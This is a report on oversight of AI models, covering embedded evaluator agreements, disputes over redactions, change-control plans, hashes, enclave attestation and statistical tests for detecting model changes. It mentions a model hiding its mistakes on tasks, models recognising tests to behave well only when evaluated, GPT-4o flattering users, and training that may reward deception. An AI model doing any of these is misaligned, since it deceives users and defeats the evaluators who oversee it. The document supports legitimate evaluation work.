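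METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings doesn't cover the lowest tier, whose evaluators investigate narrow questions and need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, started in the lowest tier.

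OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine monitoring and alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish what it finds, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The other two organisations are Apollo and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Both have described their terms in detail.

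| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| What they can see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams do | Relevant code and data, training results with rewards and reasoning, checkpoints | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with private reasoning; selected internal tests |
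| What is off limits | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI hasn't authorised | Anything OpenAI declines to add |
| Limits on publishing | Narrow redactions that METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can withhold evidence, but Apollo can explain its limits | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

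Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets the company withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

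Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the objections of Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but said the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

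By early December OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's whole scope as part of the training of a single model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

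Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, but the agreement's terms made such a dispute likely. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it tries to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. A claim that OpenAI's training doesn't encourage models to subvert their developers could cover one stage of one model's training or every stage of several models' training. The agreement limits Apollo's access to specific models and periods, so if the choice is narrow, Apollo's findings could be reliable but answer a question that interests few people.

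### When the secret is the evidence

Nearly every field in Tarn's configuration record could be public, but an embedded evaluator often has to judge how the company built the model, and the evidence for that judgment can itself be secret. If Apollo wants to show that a training method rewards deception, its best evidence is the data and the rewards, which are also what a rival would most like to copy.

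Model architecture is also hard to disclose because details that help an evaluator can help a competitor build its next model. Anthropic keeps it from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, although Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter. Architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears as text that a monitor can read. If a company claimed that its monitors would catch a misbehaving model, an evaluator would want to know whether a new design had made that harder.

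Transluce can study at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models but can't publish any results about it. The ban protects OpenAI's plans, since competitors could learn from the results what it will release next. But a company may use its newest model internally for months with fewer safeguards than a public product has, and only the company can monitor that use, so the public would learn least about these models.

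Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators see the sensitive material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't turn its examiners away, and they report to an authority that can punish it, whereas staff from the evaluator METR are at Anthropic by invitation. People may still trust METR's judgement without seeing all the evidence, but they have to trust METR itself because, unlike a financial auditor, it isn't backed by a licensing body or a legal duty.

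### Remedies for a disputed redaction

The simplest remedy is to flag redactions and say what they do to the argument. METR (2026) did this in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. It read the full text, then assessed the general scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Suppose an evaluator finds that Tarn 4 hid its mistakes in 12 of 400 tasks, and Tarn removes the passage explaining which training reward caused this. The published report could carry this note:

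> Tarn removed two paragraphs about a training reward because it considers the reward a trade secret. We agree that the reward is secret, but our finding that training caused the behaviour depends on those paragraphs.

Readers would then know that the 12 cases are documented but that they have to trust the evaluator for the explanation. Without the note, they might think the whole finding is equally well supported, or dismiss all of it. Lucas Sato of METR gave this kind of information after METR's 2025 report on GPT-5. He listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it had affected the conclusions or tone.

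Flagging takes little effort and reveals no secrets, so companies have few good reasons to refuse it. But it doesn't force a company to restore a passage. It also depends on evaluators being willing to complain about companies whose cooperation they need, and METR and Redwood have shown how that need can affect a report.

Arbitration could settle disputes between evaluators and AI companies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a partial version. Disagreements go to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This is better than leaving the decision to the staff whose work is under review. But the committee, though independent of management, is part of OpenAI's governance, and a ruling for Transluce could embarrass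 the organisation the committee serves.

An outside arbitrator would need technical knowledge, secure premises and no stake in the outcome. Retired judges do similar work in trade-secret cases, with experts to advise them. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards and could revoke accreditation, and such a body could also rule on redactions. It would need to rule quickly because AI companies replace models within months. A company would gain from delay if the disputed passage stayed secret until the ruling, but publishing it automatically after a deadline could permanently destroy a real secret if the arbitrator was slow. A short deadline, with a public note that the passage is in dispute, would limit both harms.

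The remaining option is to give the whole report to someone in authority. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, and Brundage and colleagues recommend sending unredacted reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Under the EU's Code, the AI Office already receives a company report without commercial redactions, but no American law gives a federal agency the same right. An evaluator in the United States would generally need the company's consent to hand over the full text, unless an official or a court demanded it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, could lead to such a demand.

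As with device settings, a company loses little by submitting a report to a regulator in confidence. The public gains less than it would from publication, since the regulator may do nothing with the report or fail to circulate what it knows, as the FAA did with MCAS. But a regulator with the full report could check whether a company's redactions protected secrets. It could also compare reports from several companies, which evaluators bound by separate confidentiality agreements may be unable to do.

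## Checking that the tested configuration is the one in use

An evaluator's findings apply only while the product uses the configuration the evaluator tested. US medical device law requires manufacturers to report many changes and to get approval for the important ones. An AI company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, so researchers have looked for technical ways to check whether a model has changed.

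### Which device changes need a new filing

Once the FDA has granted premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39 requires the maker to obtain approval of a supplement before making any change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* gives examples that include changes to performance or design specifications, circuits, components and principles of operation. What the maker has to file depends mainly on the data it needs to show that the changed device is safe and effective. For an ablation catheter, the rules would work roughly like this:

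| Change | What the maker files | When the change can start |
|---|---|---|
| New waveform that needs substantial new patient data | Panel-track supplement | After approval |
| Significant software or design change that laboratory or animal tests can support | 180-day supplement | After approval |
| Minor software change that the FDA agrees to review jointly with the maker | Real-time supplement | After approval |
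| Stronger warning in the instructions | Special supplement | Once the FDA confirms that the change qualifies |
| New manufacturing method that affects safety | 30-day notice | After 30 days, unless the FDA finds the notice inadequate |
| Change that doesn't affect safety or effectiveness | Entry in the annual report, or only a note in the maker's own files | Immediately |

The special supplement lets makers act quickly on safety, but it covers only certain changes to labels, quality controls and manufacturing. A maker that found its catheter was overheating the blood could warn doctors almost at once, but would generally need approval before lowering the voltage.

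The maker is also the first to judge whether a change affects safety. If it wrongly decides that a change doesn't, the FDA may learn of the change only from the next annual report or an inspection. Devices cleared through the lighter 510(k) route need a new notification only when a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or when it alters the intended use.

### Approving changes in advance

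Software makers often know what they will want to change next. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, which Congress enacted in December 2022, a maker can describe planned changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new filing. The device has to be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a maker can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added this exemption from new filings to 21 CFR 814.39.

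The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) says a plan for an AI-enabled device should have three parts. The first lists the specific changes planned. The second gives the method for developing and testing each change, with the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original. If the retrained model passes the agreed tests, the maker can install it and update the labelling. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, the maker needs a new filing to advertise that ability, because the plan didn't include it.

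The maker also has to follow the agreed method. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but needs a new filing because it has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The FDA says that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order.

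The guidance also recommends telling users on the label that the device has a change control plan and that updates may change how it performs. The public summary should describe the planned changes, the tests and the required results, leaving out trade secrets. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three-part plan.

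The FDA doesn't see the test results before each planned change reaches patients, so it relies on the maker to apply the tests honestly. By law, though, anyone who wants to show that a new device is equivalent to this one must compare it with a version the FDA has reviewed, so a series of planned changes can't become the standard for later devices without a review.

### Changes that AI users don't see

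On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. After complaints, OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had given too little information. An evaluation of GPT-4o in March would have covered a different model from the one ChatGPT users had after the update, although both had the same name.

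A change control plan might not have prevented this. OpenAI had tested the update, and the results looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, and the update would also have passed under a plan that didn't test for it. With a plan, though, users would have known that an update was coming and which tests it had passed.

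Sometimes the company doesn't know about the change either. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different version of the service. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. If a regulator had asked for the configuration in that period, Anthropic could have given an honest answer that was wrong for some customers.

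A plan for Tarn, the invented company, could let it adjust its filters weekly as long as the model still refused at least 95% of a fixed set of harmful requests. Tarn would need a new review to change the checkpoint. Someone would still have to check that Tarn kept to the plan, and researchers have proposed three technical methods that could help.

### Committing to a configuration with a hash

A hash is a kind of checksum, like the codes that European car makers supply for their emission software. Changing a single digit in a file produces a completely different hash. With a good hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

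Tarn could use this to commit itself to a configuration without revealing it:

1. Tarn puts the weights, system prompt, sampling values, filter thresholds and routing rules into separate files, and adds a long random number to each.
2. It calculates a hash for each file and sends the list of hashes to the regulator, which records the date.
3. If a dispute arises, the regulator demands one of the files, such as the system prompt, with its random number.
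4. The regulator calculates the hash again. If it matches, this is the prompt Tarn committed to.

Because each file has its own hash, Tarn can reveal the prompt and keep the weights secret. The random numbers matter because many settings are easy to guess. If a catheter maker published the hash of a pulse width between 1 and 100 microseconds, given to the nearest tenth, without adding a random number, a rival could hash all 991 possible values and see which one matched.

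A commitment stops a company from later claiming that it declared something else. If Volkswagen had filed a hash of its engine software, investigators could have proved which code it had declared, although the hash alone would not have revealed that the code recognised emissions tests. A hash also does not prove that the company runs the file it committed to. Tarn, for example, could file the hash of a cautious model and serve a different one.

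Harmless changes can also change the hash. If a company stores the same weights in a less precise number format to run them on cheaper chips, the hash will be completely different even if the answers barely change. Tarn would have to file a hash for every format it uses, and the regulator couldn't tell from the hashes whether the model behaves similarly in any two formats.

Another cryptographic tool, the zero-knowledge proof, could in principle show that a particular answer came from the committed model without revealing the model. That would deal with the problem of Tarn serving something else. But Charnock and colleagues say that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

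### Running the evaluation in an enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the enclave starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software loaded into it and signs that hash with a key that the chip maker controls. Anyone who trusts the chip maker can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check which software ran.

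*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use enclaves when the company and the auditor don't trust each other. The company supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test code and questions, and the enclave runs the tests. It releases the scores with an attestation, which goes into a public registry. Users could then check that the service they are talking to runs the model that passed. The auditor never sees the weights, and the company never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them.

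Pilots have shown that the basic idea works. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a small 2019 model that anyone can download, and harmless biology questions in place of real secrets. *Attestable Audits* presents a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, which is also downloadable. Neither pilot involved protecting the weights of a frontier model or handling the traffic of a popular product.

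Apple already uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, a service with many customers that runs AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes hashes of the server software in a public log, and the phone sends its data only to servers that can prove they run software from the log. Apple designed this to protect users' privacy, not to verify safety tests, but a user could use the same check to detect that a model's configuration had changed.

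Physical attack is the most serious weakness of attestation in AI evaluations, because the company under test often owns or rents the machines. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept data on its way to a server's memory. They extracted signing keys from enclaves and could forge attestations that looked genuine. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a dishonest AI company might have. An evaluator could reduce the risk by using servers in a data centre that neither side controls.

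Other failures don't require an attack:

- The results can leak secrets. A malicious auditor could write test code that copies part of the weights into the output, so the company needs to read the code or limit the output to a few numbers.
- An attestation shows which model ran, but not whether it behaved normally. A model that recognises tests could behave well in the enclave and badly outside it.
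- Filters or routing rules outside the enclave can change what users get without affecting the attestation.
- Users can check the product only if the company also serves it from enclaves, which for most AI products would mean rebuilding the service.

Enclaves are also awkward to run. Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time.

### Comparing outputs

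An outsider who can't get a hash or an attestation can still send the same prompts to two services and compare the answers. The comparison needs statistics, because a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even when nothing has changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early test of this kind for models whose weights anyone can download. Several companies may sell access to the same downloadable model, and some alter it to save money or add features, possibly without telling customers. The test takes in answers from the commercial service and answers from the original weights. It scores the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they contain the same piece of text. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources should be about as similar as answers from one source. The test calculates:

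gap = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the gap each time to see how large a gap can arise by chance. If the real gap is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried.

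They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original weights. Such a difference doesn't show that a company was cheating or that its version was worse, and running the weights in a less precise format can be a reasonable way to lower the price. But a customer who has read a safety evaluation of the original would want to know about the change.

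*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found serious limits to the same test. When the test was applied to smaller models that a provider had stored less precisely, its chance of detecting the change stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about the false alarm rate of a test at the usual 5% level. Two copies of the same model could also give noticeably different answers, even from a reputable provider, because companies use different software to run models. A failed comparison could therefore be caused by the software rather than the weights.

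A dishonest provider can also make detection harder by serving a cheaper model for only some requests, or by spotting prompts that look like tests and sending them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test for such cases that uses prompts resembling ordinary traffic and needs only one answer to each from the service. For each prompt, the tester generates many answers with a trusted copy of the model and checks where the service's answer ranks among them on some score. If the models are identical, the service's answers should land at every rank about equally often.

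Both tests need a trusted copy for comparison, which outsiders don't have when a model's weights are private. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead has the tester record a service's answers on one date, send prompts again later, and test whether the model has changed. The method aims to detect changes such as further training, less precise weights and a new system prompt, and the experiments included commercial services. The paper emphasizes cost because the tester has to keep repeating the check.

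This approach can show that something changed, but not what. It also can't show whether the first day's configuration matched the one an official evaluator had tested. The evaluator could check this by keeping the answers from the original test as the baseline. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continuing access to a model even after the company has replaced it, which would also let them collect new answers from the old version.

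### How many prompts does a test need?

Suppose Tarn 4 refused 95% of harmful requests when the university laboratory tested it, and the laboratory wants to know if the rate has since fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, counting changes in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The number of prompts for each configuration is approximately:

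n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 0.95 and 0.90, the squared term is about 7.85, the square bracket is 0.1375 and the bottom of the fraction is 0.0025. The answer is 432 prompts for each configuration, or 864 in total. Smaller falls take far more prompts, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number:

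| Refusal rate falls from 95% to | Prompts for each configuration |
|---|---|
| 85% | 138 |
| 90% | 432 |
| 92.5% | 1,468 |
| 94% | 8,155 |

The prompts have to be different from one another. Sending one prompt 432 times would measure only how Tarn 4 responds to that prompt.

Suppose the laboratory counts 410 refusals out of 432 in the original test (94.9%) and 398 out of 432 now (92.1%). The difference isn't statistically significant, so Tarn 4 passes. But the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about −0.5 to 6.1 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no change and with a fall larger than the one the laboratory was worried about. The laboratory should publish that interval along with the result.

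Even a narrow interval around zero would not prove that the configurations are identical, because the test measures only the refusal rate on one kind of prompt. Tarn could have changed the model so that it refuses more questions about weapons and fewer about hacking, leaving the overall rate the same. Tarn could also have made the model much better at breaking into computers without affecting refusals.

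Partial substitution is harder to detect. If Tarn served the weaker configuration for half of all requests, the overall rate would fall only to 92.5%, and a test with 432 prompts would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the drop.

Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of fast-changing parts of AI products, alongside periodic in-depth assessments and extra reviews after major changes. But a laboratory that ran this test every week on an unchanged product would expect two or three false alarms a year. If it repeated the test on fresh prompts after each alarm before accusing Tarn, it would expect a confirmed false alarm only about once every eight years. The repeat would miss a real fall to 90% one time in five, although the laboratory would have another chance to catch it the following week.
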